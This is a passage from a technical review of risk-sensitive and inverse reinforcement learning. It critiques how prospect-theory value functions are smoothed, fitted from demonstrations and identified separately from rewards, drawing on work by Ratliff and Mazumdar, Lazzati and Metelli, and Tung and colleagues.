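Shen and colleagues handle the flat ends of the curve differently, by replacing v with a straight line outside the range of errors possible once learning has finished. If v0 = 0 and v(0) = 0, correct Q-values are at most M/(1 − γ) in magnitude, so these errors are at most 2M/(1 − γ) in magnitude. The replacement keeps the slope above zero everywhere and leaves the solution unchanged.

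The table compares the two methods for rewards between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.9, λ = 2.25, ε = 0.01 and the largest permitted α.

| | Exponents 0.88 | Exponents 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest K that meets the radius condition | 43 | 3,317 |
| Largest error allowed by that K | 88 | 6,636 |
| Guaranteed reduction in distance per update | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| Largest error under Shen and colleagues' bound | 20 | 20 |
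| Guaranteed reduction in distance per update | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In both cases the correct Q-values are between −10 and 10, so a radius of 3,317 is far larger than needed. The radius condition guarantees that a solution exists but gives little information about how quickly a program will find it.

Shen and colleagues prove that the Q-values of an agent learning from random experience converge with probability one. Ratliff and Mazumdar claimed the same for their own method in 2017, but in the journal version they claim convergence only with high probability, because T is known to shrink distances only within the radius.

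### How smoothing changes risk sensitivity

Ratliff and Mazumdar write that the ℓ-prospect function has the same risk sensitivity as the original function with the same parameters. This is true of the direction the curve bends, which still depends only on whether each exponent is below or above 1.

However, smoothing changes how strongly the function bends. Economists measure this by dividing the rate at which the slope falls by the slope itself. For a gain of x, the result is (1 − ζ+)/x for the original function and (1 − ζ+)/(x + ε) for the smoothed one. By this measure, the smoothed function is half as curved as the original when x equals ε, but only about 1% less curved when x is 100 times ε.

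This difference affects how the agent values small gambles. Suppose both exponents are 0.5, λ is 2.25 and the agent applies v to its errors. With the original function, it values an even chance of a prize or nothing at 16.5% of the prize, whatever its size. With an ε of 0.01, it values the gamble at 16.9% of a prize of 100 but 24.4% of a prize of 0.1. With exponents of 0.88, the same ε raises the value for the prize of 0.1 only from 28.5% to 29.4%.

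Since ε is in the same units as the reward, rescaling the reward without rescaling ε changes the agent's preferences, even when the exponents are equal. A programmer who measures money in thousands of dollars and sets ε to 0.01 adds $10 to every gain and loss.

If the exponents are equal, smoothing has no effect on how much a loss weighs relative to a gain of the same size, which remains λ at every amount. If they differ, the slope just below the reference point divided by the slope just above it is

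(k− × ζ−) / (k+ × ζ+) × ε^(ζ− − ζ+)

This ratio is Köbberling and Wakker's index of loss aversion. For the person with k− = 2, k+ = 1, ζ− = 0.9 and ζ+ = 0.7, the index is about 1.02 when ε = 0.01, so the person is barely loss-averse about very small outcomes. The index rises to 1.62 when ε = 0.1 and falls to 0.65 when ε = 0.001. Whether this person counts as loss-averse therefore depends on ε, which the programmer chose for numerical reasons.

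The next table shows how many times as much a loss weighs as a gain of the same size for this person.

| Size of outcome | Original function | ℓ-prospect, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Smoothing hardly matters for outcomes of 1 or more. For the smallest outcomes it reverses the preference, because the original function gives more weight to the gain. The smoothed version is arguably more realistic here, but only because ε happens to be large enough.

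Ratliff and Mazumdar used these four parameters for a simulated agent that moves around a grid. Most squares have a reward of 0.1 or −0.1, so an ε of 0.01 is a tenth the size of most rewards and is not negligible. Ratliff and Mazumdar place another agent from the same simulations, with k− = 5, k+ = 1, ζ− = 1.5 and ζ+ = 0.7, among those that weigh losses most heavily. With an ε of 0.01, however, its index is only 0.27, so it weighs very small gains almost four times as heavily as very small losses.

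### The kink that remains

Ratliff and Mazumdar's theorems assume that v has a continuous derivative, meaning that its slope never jumps. The 2017 version states that the ℓ-prospect function meets their assumptions for all parameters. This is incorrect, because the function still has a kink at the reference point unless the slopes on the two sides match:

k− × ζ− × ε^(ζ− − 1) = k+ × ζ+ × ε^(ζ+ − 1)

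If the exponents are equal, the slopes match only when k− equals k+, so the assumption excludes every loss-averse agent with equal exponents. If the exponents differ, the slopes match at exactly one value of ε, about 0.0089 for the person in the table. In the journal version, the result about the radius covers only ℓ-prospect functions that satisfy the assumption. Read literally, the result leaves out most of the agents that the function was meant to describe.

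The convergence argument works without the assumption because it only requires that, between any two errors, the change in v divided by the change in the error is at least m and at most L. A kinked curve can meet this requirement, with m and L as the smallest and largest slopes on either side of the kink. Shen and colleagues' proof assumes nothing more, and their examples include a function made of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Ratliff and Mazumdar's proof that a suitable K exists also treats the slopes on the two sides separately.

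The derivative matters more in their theorem about fitting the parameters. Their formula for how a Q-value changes with a parameter multiplies by the slope of v at each error, and at the kink there are two slopes to choose from. An action whose outcome is certain has an error of zero for every parameter value, so a program will encounter the kink often, even though they prove that the Q-values have a derivative for almost all parameter values.

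For these actions, the choice of slope does not matter. When the error is zero, v is zero whatever the parameters are, and the formula reduces to the slope multiplied by an expression that must equal zero, so any positive slope gives the same answer. An uncertain action can also have an outcome exactly at the kink, but usually only for particular parameter values, where the derivative may jump. Ratliff and Mazumdar's formula therefore probably works for loss-averse agents almost everywhere, but their theorem would need a weaker assumption and a revised proof to show this.

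## Estimating the function from behaviour

*Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to estimate the parameters of v from a record of an agent's choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar extended the method in a longer paper that year and in the 2020 journal version. The observer knows the reward and the transition probabilities, and infers only how the agent turns its errors into subjective value. Standard IRL infers the reward instead, so Mazumdar and colleagues considered it an unsuitable comparison.

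An observer can plausibly know the reward when a person bets money, but not when a driver weighs a delay against a near miss. Singh and colleagues inferred both the costs and the attitude to risk from their participants' driving. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) also inferred the reward together with a parameter of cumulative prospect theory, but from 100 simulated demonstrations.

### From demonstrations to parameters

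A demonstration is a sequence of states with the action the agent took in each. The observer chooses a formula for v, such as the ℓ-prospect function, and then follows these steps:

1. Choose starting values for k−, k+, ζ− and ζ+.
2. Compute the Q-values of an agent with this v by applying the update map T until the table stops changing.
3. Turn the Q-values into choice probabilities with the noisy-choice rule.
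4. Score the parameters by how probable they make the observed choices.
5. Calculate how the score changes with each parameter, and move the parameters in the direction that raises it fastest.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the score no longer improves.

The same procedure can estimate β and the discount factor γ, but the experiments fixed both.

The score is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observed choice. Ratliff and Mazumdar show that raising it brings the model's choice probabilities closer to the observed frequencies in each state, with more weight on the states that the agent visited often.

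(The published formulas contain a slip. All three papers leave out the minus sign in what they call the negative log-likelihood. The conference paper moves uphill on it, which is correct, but the two later versions move downhill, which would make the fit worse. The programs presumably did the right thing.)

### How the Q-values change with a parameter

Step 5 is the difficult one because changing a parameter of v changes how the agent values the surprise at the current step, as well as the Q-values of all later steps and possibly which action is best next. The same difficulty arises when the reward is the unknown, as *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains.

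Neu and Szepesvári solved the problem for an unknown reward in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012). A tiny change in a parameter switches the best next action only if two actions are tied, so for almost all parameter values a program can treat the best next action as fixed. The derivative of the Q-values then satisfies an equation much like the one for the Q-values, and a program can solve it the same way. Ratliff and Mazumdar adapted this to an agent with a known reward and an unknown v.

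Let φ(s, a) be the rate at which Q(s, a) changes with one parameter θ. With an acceptance level of zero, v averages zero over the agent's errors whatever the value of θ, so the rate of change of that average must also be zero:

expected value of [∂v/∂θ + v′(error) × (γφ(s′, a*) − φ(s, a))] = 0

Here ∂v/∂θ is the change in v at a fixed error, v′ is the slope of v, s′ is the next state and a* is the best action there. The part in round brackets is the change in the error itself. Solving for φ(s, a) gives:

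φ(s, a) = expected value of [∂v/∂θ + γ × v′(error) × φ(s′, a*)] / expected value of v′(error)

The right-hand side contains φ for the next state, so the program starts with φ at zero everywhere and updates it repeatedly. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these updates converge for the same reason the Q-values do, provided the slopes of v are finite and above zero, as they are for the ℓ-prospect function. The program runs this procedure once for each parameter.

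The effect on the choice probabilities follows from the noisy-choice rule:

rate of change of log P(a in s) = β × [φ(s, a) − average of φ over all actions in s, weighted by their probabilities]

Raising a parameter therefore makes an action more likely if it raises that action's Q-value by more than the average.

### One update at the stall

Suppose the person at the stall refuses the bet nine times out of ten. The observer sets both exponents to 0.88, k+ to 1 and β to 0.1, and estimates only k−, starting from 2.25. The Q-value of accepting is then −40.2, so the model predicts that the person accepts 1.8% of the time, less than the observed 10%.

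A win is 150.2 above the Q-value, where v has a slope of 0.482. A loss is 59.8 below it, where the slope is 1.212. Raising k− by one unit would lower the value of the loss by 59.8^0.88 = 36.6 and leave the value of the win unchanged. The process ends after the bet, so there is no later φ to add:

φ = (0.5 × −36.6) / (0.5 × 0.482 + 0.5 × 1.212) = −21.6

Increasing k− by 0.1 lowers the Q-value of accepting by about 2.2. The score changes by 0.1 × (0.100 − 0.018) × −21.6 = −0.178 per unit of k−, so the observer should lower k−.

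Because this rate gives only the direction of the update, Ratliff and Mazumdar choose its size with a backtracking line search, which tries a long step first and shortens it until the score improves. A step of 8 times the rate would lower k− to 0.83. The model would then predict that the person accepts 84% of the time, and the score would fall from −0.42 to −1.65. Halving the step takes k− to 1.54, where the predicted acceptance rate is 12% and the score is −0.33. One update therefore brings k− close to its best value, 1.59. Testing a shorter step requires only new Q-values, so it takes less computation than finding a new direction, which also requires a new φ for every parameter.

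In this example the score has a single peak. With four parameters and many states it can have several peaks, and the program may stop at a lower one. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore run it from five random starting points and keep the result with the best score. An observer of real people could do the same, because the score depends only on the demonstrations.

The direction of each update also depends on how the observer writes the parameters, so using the logarithm of k− instead of k− would lead to a different path. Neu and Szepesvári avoid this dependence with the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. Ratliff and Mazumdar mention the natural gradient as an option, but their published algorithm uses the ordinary gradient.

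### Tests in Grid World

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on simulated agents in Grid World, a standard test problem in which an agent moves between squares by choosing one of eight directions. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. Green squares have a reward of +1 and black squares a reward of −1, and the agent can't leave a green or black square once it enters. Dark grey squares have a reward of −0.1 and all others +0.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and β is 4.

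If the agent collects the reward at every step, as the set-up implies, reaching a green square is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and falling into a black one is worth −20. Even a small chance of slipping therefore matters, and agents with different attitudes to risk take different routes. Ratliff and Mazumdar chose five sets of parameters that produced five different routes, sampled 1,000 trajectories from each agent, and fitted the same kind of function the agent had.

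The error is the total-variation distance between the true and fitted policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their choice probabilities. For example, if an agent goes north 60% of the time and east 40%, and the fitted model goes north 58.5% and east 41.5%, the distance is 0.015. The table gives the average over all states.

| Profile | k− | k+ | ζ− | ζ+ | Error, prospect | Error, ℓ-prospect |
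|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

Every fitted model had the same most likely route as the true agent. The errors were smaller with the ℓ-prospect function in all five cases, but most of the differences were slight, and only the one in profile 5 was much larger. In profile 2 the exponents are 1, so the two functions are the same straight line and the two true agents are identical. The difference of 0.005 in error there must come from the sampled trajectories or from the search, which can still run into infinite slopes when it tries other exponents.

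None of the five profiles has the S-shape of prospect theory, which requires both exponents below 1. In profile 1, v is convex for both gains and losses, and in profiles 3 to 5 it is concave for both. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that people typically have both exponents below 1, so their main test omits the agents that most resemble people.

In the conference paper, Mazumdar and colleagues did test such agents. They set both exponents to 0.5, varied k−, and sampled 10,000 trajectories from each agent in a similar grid. They reported the sum of the absolute differences without halving it. After halving, the errors for the original prospect function range from 0.013 to 0.072, with the largest for the most risk-averse agent. The method was therefore less accurate for some S-shaped functions, even with ten times as many trajectories. The comparison is rough because these agents had a β of 0.5 and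 chose much more randomly. An action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is 55 times as likely as the alternative with a β of 4, but only 1.6 times as likely with a β of 0.5.

### Fitting the wrong function

Nobody knows the exact form of a real person's v, so Ratliff and Mazumdar also fitted functions whose form differed from the agent's. They sampled 10,000 trajectories from an agent with an S-shaped prospect function (k− = 2, k+ = 1, ζ− = 0.9, ζ+ = 0.7). One of the functions they fitted was the entropic map, exp(ηy), whose single parameter η sets the attitude to risk. It cannot be S-shaped because it curves in the same direction everywhere.

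| Fitted function | Average error | Standard deviation across states |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| ℓ-prospect | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Entropic map | 0.054 | 0.12 |

All three fitted models reproduced the agent's most likely route. The entropic map had the largest average error, and its large standard deviation means it was far off in some states. It is also the only one of the three functions that is wrong in an important way. The prospect function has the correct form, and the ℓ-prospect function differs from it only by a small ε, so their low errors are little evidence of how well the method works when v is poorly chosen.

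(The entropic map cannot have been exactly as Ratliff and Mazumdar describe it. They set the acceptance level to zero, but exp(ηy) is always positive, so its average can never be zero and no Q-value solves the equation. When η is negative, the function also falls as outcomes improve. They probably used a shifted and rescaled version such as (exp(ηy) − 1)/η, which avoids both problems.)

In a similar test, Mazumdar and colleagues found that the model with the less accurate policy gave the right route. They fitted two functions to the behaviour of an agent with a prospect function. The entropic map reproduced the agent's most likely route exactly, with an average policy error of 0.048 after halving. The other function, an S-shaped curve made from logarithms, had an average error of only 0.011 but gave a more cautious route than the agent's. The route depends only on the most likely action in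 each state along it, so a model can get the route right while misjudging how strongly the agent prefers each action. A model can also get the route wrong through a small error if two actions are almost equally likely.

### How much data the method needs

Ratliff and Mazumdar then fitted an entropic map to datasets with different numbers of trajectories, x, from an agent that also had an entropic map. The average error was close to 0.04 × x^(−0.54), which is about 0.003 for 100 trajectories and 0.001 for 1,000, so four times as much data roughly halves the error.

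They had expected a rate like this. The distance between the fitted policy and the true one is at most the distance from the fitted policy to the observed frequencies plus the distance from those frequencies to the true policy. This last distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in a state the agent has visited n times. But their formula guarantees very little in practice. With eight actions, 1,000 visits and 95% confidence, it only limits the error to 0.86, even though the error can never exceed 1.

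Ratliff and Mazumdar conclude from the match between the two rates that the method's accuracy depends mainly on the data and not on the difficulty of finding the highest peak. But they measured the curve on a model with one parameter, for which the search had found the true value every time. When they fitted four parameters with 1,000 trajectories, the errors were between 0.010 and 0.047, at least ten times what the curve predicts. With 10,000 trajectories, the error was still 0.015, although ten times as much data should have cut it by a factor of about 3.5. The agents differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that the search limits the accuracy when the observer fits v.

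### Simulated passengers and real prices

The second application models a passenger in Washington, D.C., who wants a ride at 5 a.m. and can either take one at the current price or wait. The state is the time and the surge multiplier, which is 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2. The reward for riding is the passenger's satisfaction minus the fare. The fare is the multiplier times the sum of the base, per-mile and per-minute charges. Waiting has a fixed negative reward, and a passenger who is still waiting at the deadline has to ride.

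Ratliff and Mazumdar took the charges and travel times from published Uber data. To estimate how the price multiplier changes, they used two weeks of prices that other researchers had collected every three minutes in November 2016. At the normal price, the multiplier has an 88% chance of being the same three minutes later. At a multiplier of 2.2, it has a 45% chance of falling. They invented the rest, including the passengers, the cost of waiting, and a satisfaction level that declines steadily with time.

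They simulated passengers with three attitudes to risk and averaged the errors over ten starting points. The errors ranged from 0.006 to 0.013 for the prospect function and from 0.007 to 0.011 for the ℓ-prospect function, fitted to the same kind of agent. Smoothing made little difference here.

The more loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride, which makes sense because waiting is a gamble on the next price, while riding leaves only the travel time uncertain. The effect of curvature is less clear, since more risk-averse passengers ride more often according to the text but less often according to the caption of the corresponding figure. The journal version leaves out the whole experiment. At most, the experiment shows that the program works in a decision process with realistic prices. It provides no evidence about how loss-averse Uber passengers are, because the data didn't include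 any real passenger's choices.

### What a small policy error shows

A small policy error shows that the program found parameters that predict the agent's choices well in the environment where the observer watched it. This takes more than copying the recorded choices, because the error is averaged over all states, including ones the agent rarely visits. Neu and Szepesvári point out that methods which only imitate the observed choices have trouble in such states.

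But a small error does not show that the program recovered the parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the fitted entropic maps matched the true ones, but they do not list the fitted values of k−, k+, ζ− and ζ+ alongside the true values. Some differences in the parameters could not affect the policy, since doubling both k− and k+ leaves every Q-value unchanged when the acceptance level is zero. Others may have no effect in one environment and a large effect in another.

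The table uses the bet at the stall as an example for three agents that apply v to their errors, with a β of 0.1. The last column covers a new bet, with a 10% chance of winning 3,000 and a 90% chance of losing 100.

| Exponents | λ | Accepts the even bet | Accepts the new bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 0.88 | 1.59 | 10% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 10% | Under 0.1% |

The three agents behave identically in this and every other even bet, whatever the amounts. An observer who saw only even bets could fit any of the agents with zero policy error, but might then be completely wrong about the new bet. Grid World has a similar limitation. Its demonstrations cover many squares but only a narrow range of gambles, because nearly every move carries the same 7% chance of slipping.

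Lazzati and Metelli prove a related result for agents that apply a utility function to their total return. Many utility functions can explain the same policy, and some of these mispredict the agent when either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. They also show that demonstrations from several environments reduce the problem. Their agents always take the best action, whereas Ratliff and Mazumdar's agents choose noisily, which also reveals how strongly they prefer one action to another. Ratliff and Mazumdar's observer therefore learns more from each state, though still not enough in the example above.

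Mazumdar and colleagues had a reason not to compare their method with standard IRL, but they could have compared it with a risk-neutral agent that has the same known reward. Such a model has nothing to fit except possibly β. If its error were only slightly above 0.015, the fitted v would add little in this grid. A better test would add a second grid with a much higher chance of slipping, so that the observer could fit v in one grid and use it to predict the agent's choices in the other.

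### The missing reference point

All of these experiments set the reference point y0 to zero instead of estimating it. In the journal version, Ratliff and Mazumdar list estimating y0 and the acceptance level among the open questions.

More data could help to estimate the acceptance level, which changes how the agent values gambles, but could not help to estimate y0. Raising y0 subtracts a constant from every reward. Grid World never ends, so this lowers every Q-value by the same amount, 20 × y0, and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. An observer therefore could not estimate y0 there from any number of trajectories. In the ride-sharing problem, the process ends when the passenger rides, so y0 does affect behaviour. But a y0 of 1 has exactly the same effect as lowering the reward for each wait by 0.95, so an observer who is unsure how much the passenger dislikes waiting could not distinguish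 the two.

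## Telling the reward apart from the risk attitude

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would determine it uniquely. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model with an acceptance level of zero, the Q-values solve the same equation for every action in every state:

expected value of v(reward + γ × best next Q-value − Q(s, a)) = 0

Under the noisy-choice rule, the choice probabilities depend only on β times the differences between Q-values in the same state. If two sets of parameters give the same products, an observer cannot tell the sets apart, however long the agent acts.

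### What no choice can reveal

Multiplying k+ and k− by the same positive number c multiplies the left side of the equation by c. The right side is 0, so the same Q-values still solve it. A person with k+ = 1 and k− = 2.25 therefore makes the same choices in every process as a person with k+ = 10 and k− = 22.5, and only the ratio k−/k+ is identifiable. Watching the agent while it is still learning would not help, because doubling both scale parameters changes each update in the same way as doubling the learning rate α.

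The reference point y0 is subtracted from every error before v acts on it. Suppose every Q-value falls by the same amount d. The error then rises by d, because the agent expected less, and falls by γd, because the next state is also worth less. The net rise is (1 − γ)d. If d is y0/(1 − γ), this rise exactly cancels the subtraction of y0, so the lowered Q-values solve the equation. In a process that never ends, a constant y0 therefore lowers every Q-value by

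y0 / (1 − γ)

and changes no choice. Kang proves the same for standard IRL, where a non-zero average in the agent's hidden shocks moves every Q-value by a constant and leaves the policy alone.

When episodes end, the value of the final state is fixed at zero and cannot fall with the rest. If exactly n steps remain, including the current one, the Q-value falls by

y0 × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

This still changes nothing if all the options last equally long. At the stall, accepting and declining both end the episode after one step, so a y0 of 10 lowers both Q-values by 10. In the street, however, going home takes one step and visiting the stall takes two. If the person would decline the bet anyway, a y0 of 10 lowers the Q-value of going home from 0 to −10 and that of visiting the stall from −1 to −20. With β = 0.1, the chance of walking to the stall falls from 48% to 27%. An observer could explain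 this equally well by assuming that the walk has a reward of −10 instead of −1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, gives the general rule that constant shifts in the reward are harmless only if something fixes or controls the length of the episodes.

A constant shift is one case of a larger ambiguity. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. This is called potential-based shaping, and it preserves the best policies of a risk-neutral agent. It also preserves the choices of an agent that applies v to its errors. If each Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s), every error is exactly what it was before, so the shape of v makes no difference. (In a process that ends, Φ must be zero at the end.)

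Suppose a refundable deposit gives a reward of −100 when it is paid and +100 when it is returned. Without discounting, this differs from having no deposit only by a potential Φ of −100 in the state between the two payments. If v acts on the total return, the agent behaves identically in both cases, so even an observer who knew v exactly could not recover the reward from the agent's choices alone. The ambiguity is smaller if v acts on each reward separately, because a loss-averse agent then refuses the deposit.

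### Reward scale, noise and curvature

If the exponents are equal, multiplying every reward by c makes every Q-value c times as large, because v of every error is multiplied by c^ζ and the average of these values is still zero. Dividing β by c then restores the original choice probabilities, so an observer who does not know the unit of the reward can learn only the product of β and the reward's scale.

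If the exponents differ, choices stay the same only if k−/k+ is also multiplied by c^(ζ+ − ζ−). The ratio k−/k+ is then identifiable only if the scale of the reward is fixed, and without that scale an estimate of the ratio does not measure loss aversion. With the ℓ-prospect function, ε must also be multiplied by c.

Knowing the reward removes these problems but leaves others. For an even bet with equal exponents, the model gives the better outcome a weight of

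w = 1 / (1 + λ^(1/ζ))

so λ and ζ matter only through λ^(1/ζ). That is why agents with quite different exponents can agree on every even bet. The noise parameter β adds another unknown. The table shows four people who all refuse the bet at the stall nine times out of ten. Their exponents are 0.88 and v acts on their errors.

| β | λ | Accepts an even bet to win 200 or lose 100 | Accepts a sure 20 |
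|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.43 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 76% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 1.13 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The less consistently a person chooses, the more they must dislike the bet to refuse it so often. An observer who guessed the consistency parameter β could therefore infer almost any loss aversion λ above 1. But the sure 20 involves no surprise once the person has learned to expect it, so its Q-value is 20 whatever the value function v is, and how often the person accepts it depends only on β. The observer can estimate β from sure offers and then estimate v from risky ones.

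Separating λ from the exponent requires bets with different odds. Rearranging the model's formula for the weight w of an outcome with probability p gives a straight line:

log(w / (1 − w)) = (1/ζ) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log λ]

If someone values an even chance of 100 at 28.5 and a 90% chance of 100 at 82.9, the line through these two points gives an exponent of about 0.88 and a λ of about 2.25. If the exponents for gains and losses differed, the observer would also have to vary the stakes.

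A model can be wrong even when the data determine its parameters. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study valued chances of 5%, 50% and 95% of winning $100 at $14, $36 and $78. The line that best fits these answers gives an exponent of 1.9 and a λ of 2.0. Their answers for losses of $100 give an exponent of 1.4 and a λ of 0.6. The same students would be loss-averse when they could only win and the opposite when they could only lose. No single λ fits both sets of answers, but an observer who had seen only one set would have no reason to suspect a problem.

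### Why the person refused the bet

The person at the stall might refuse the bet because of the reward, loss aversion, or where they place the reference point. The table compares four explanations that all predict the same 10% acceptance rate.

In the first row, the person is risk-neutral but dislikes the stall as much as losing 27. The last three rows use exponents of 0.88. In the second and third, the person is loss-averse. In the fourth, the person has no loss aversion (λ is 1) but already counts the 100 they are carrying as lost, so y0 is −100. Losing the bet is worth nothing to them, declining is a gain of 100, and winning is a gain of 210. Because v flattens as gains grow, the sure 100 is slightly better than the bet.

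| Explanation | Original bet | Sure 20 for accepting | Stakes ten times as high | 100 added to every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the stall | 10% | 33% | 91% | 10% |
| λ of 1.59, v on errors | 10% | 88% | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| λ of 1.85, v on money | 10% | 80% | Under 0.1% | 44% |
| y0 of −100, v on money | 10% | Over 99% | 44% | 67% |

In the last column, declining also pays 100. The first three explanations use a β of 0.1. The fourth needs a β of 0.97, because curvature alone makes the bet only a little worse than declining. If v acts on errors, the reference point cannot explain the refusal, because y0 lowers the values of accepting and declining equally.

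The sure offer is the best first test because it involves no risk, so the person's risk attitude cannot change which option is better. The observer raises the sure amount until the person accepts half the time. That amount will be 27 if the person dislikes the stall and zero under the other explanations. A result in between would suggest a mixture. For example, if the amount were 10, dislike would account for 10 of the 22 by which accepting falls short of declining, and λ would be 1.33 instead of 1.59.

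The test can miss a dislike of gambling itself. Someone with a moral objection to betting would take a free 20 but still refuse the bet. Raising the stakes distinguishes this person from a loss-averse one, provided the objection does not grow with the stakes. If it did, no bet could tell the two apart, and the observer would have to ask the person.

### Learning the risk attitude when the reward is known

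Lazzati and Metelli study the easier half of the problem, in which the observer knows the reward and the transition probabilities and infers only the utility U that the agent applies to its total reward. They require U to be continuous and strictly increasing, and they fix its values at the lowest and highest possible totals because stretching or shifting U doesn't change the agent's choices. The observer then looks for every U that makes the observed policy optimal, a set they call the feasible set.

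In their example of a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150, suppose the odds are even, the person takes the €50, and U is fixed so that U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 150. The choice shows that U(50) is at least 75, but U(100) could be anything between U(50) and 150. The table gives two utilities in the feasible set.

| | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| U(50) | 80 | 110 |
| U(100) | 90 | 140 |
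| Sure 50, or an even chance of 150 | Sure 50 | Sure 50 |
| Sure 50, or a 60% chance of 150 | Gamble | Sure 50 |
| Sure 100, or an even chance of 50 or 150 | Gamble | Sure 100 |

The second choice differs from the first only in its odds, and the third has different rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that there are cases of both kinds of failure in which no policy is best under both utilities in the new process.

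They also prove that choosing the wrong utility from the feasible set can spoil two other uses of the utility, imitation and judging how much the person would like a new policy. In imitation, a policy that is almost perfect under one compatible utility can fall short by at least 1 under another. When judging a new policy, two compatible utilities can give values that differ by 1. The proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

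Observing the person in more environments shrinks the feasible set. If the person were indifferent between a sure €50 and a 53% chance of €150, U(50) would have to be about 80, and the observer could find U for every other amount in the same way. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who knew all the best policies for every possible reward and every set of transition probabilities could determine U uniquely, as long as the process had at least three states, two actions and two steps. No real observer has this much data, and with only a few environments, the feasible set will usually still contain curves both with and without a kink, so the observer can't tell whether the person is loss-averse.

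Lazzati and Metelli wrote two programs for this problem. Both compute how much utility the person's policy loses under a candidate U, compared with the best possible policy, and add up the losses over all the environments. If the sum is zero, U is compatible. The first program checks whether a candidate's sum is within a chosen limit. The second starts from an arbitrary curve and adjusts it step by step to reduce the sum.

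Lazzati and Metelli ran the second program on their 15 lab members' answers about the five-step process. It converged much faster with very large step sizes, whichever curve it started from. For one participant, the best step size was 100. They explain that so many utilities were compatible with a single environment that even crude steps reached a compatible utility. When they simulated several environments, much smaller step sizes could work best. The quick convergence on the human data therefore suggests that those data did little to narrow down the utility, and the curve the program found may be far from the participant's actual attitude to risk.

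An observer who has to act before resolving the ambiguity can choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards compatible with the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this method for unknown rewards in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but the same calculation works when the risk attitude is also uncertain.

Suppose an assistant must answer for the person at the stall and knows only that the first or second explanation in the table of refusals is correct. At ten times the stakes, accepting is worth +23 if the person dislikes the stall and −220 if they are loss-averse. The assistant should decline, because declining risks missing 23 while accepting risks losing 220. Accepting the sure 20 is worth −7 under the first explanation and +20 under the second, so the assistant should accept. The worst-case losses of 23 and 7 also measure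 how much the ambiguity matters in each decision. Choosing the smaller worst-case loss protects only against the explanations considered, so the assistant could still do badly if the person had some third reason.

### Learning both at once from simulated users

Tung and colleagues tried to solve the harder problem of learning the reward and the risk attitude together. Their data were comparisons between pairs of robot actions, which are simpler than demonstrations because each comparison is a single choice. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated 50 outcomes of each action and recorded five features, including the distance to the nearest pedestrian, progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with a weight of 0.30 on progress and −0.25 on collisions.

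The simulations included three kinds of user. One followed expected utility theory with a linear utility function, which made it risk-neutral. The other two followed CPT, one with the 1992 parameters and one with stronger biases.

| User | Exponents | λ | Weighting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 parameters | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 and 0.69 |
| Stronger biases | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

One learning program used the risk-neutral model and estimated only the five weights. The other used CPT and estimated the CPT parameters as well. Tung and colleagues measured regret, the value the true user would lose by accepting the action the program chose, in scenes outside the training data. They repeated each test with five random seeds. Each program had lower regret than the other when its model matched the user. For both kinds of CPT user, the CPT program's regret fell steadily as it received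 more comparisons.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the risk-neutral program distorts the reward to account for the user's caution, and that the CPT program can separate the reward from the caution. The first claim fits the stall example, where a risk-neutral observer infers a nonexistent penalty of 27. The results don't establish the second claim, because low regret shows only that a program chose good actions in similar scenes. It could do that with the wrong weights and a wrong λ if the errors offset each other. A direct test would compare the estimated weights and parameters with the true ones, which are available in a simulation.

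Two details of the set-up also affect how well the result applies to people. Tung and colleagues took the weighting parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula but used them in a different formula, by the economist Drazen Prelec. A 1% chance of a loss then has a weight of 5.7% instead of 4.0%, so the simulated users give rare losses more weight than the 1992 estimates imply. Also, if a collision has a 1% chance, 50 simulated outcomes will include no collision 61% of the time, and in those cases the data cannot show how the user responds to the rarest collisions.

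### What a wrong model does to the reward

In Tung's experiment, one of the two programs always had the right kind of model. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, and ask how far from the truth an inferred reward can be when the model is wrong. In particular, they examine the case where the observer has the right formula but the wrong parameters. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as a way to find out how much of a model's error researchers have to remove.

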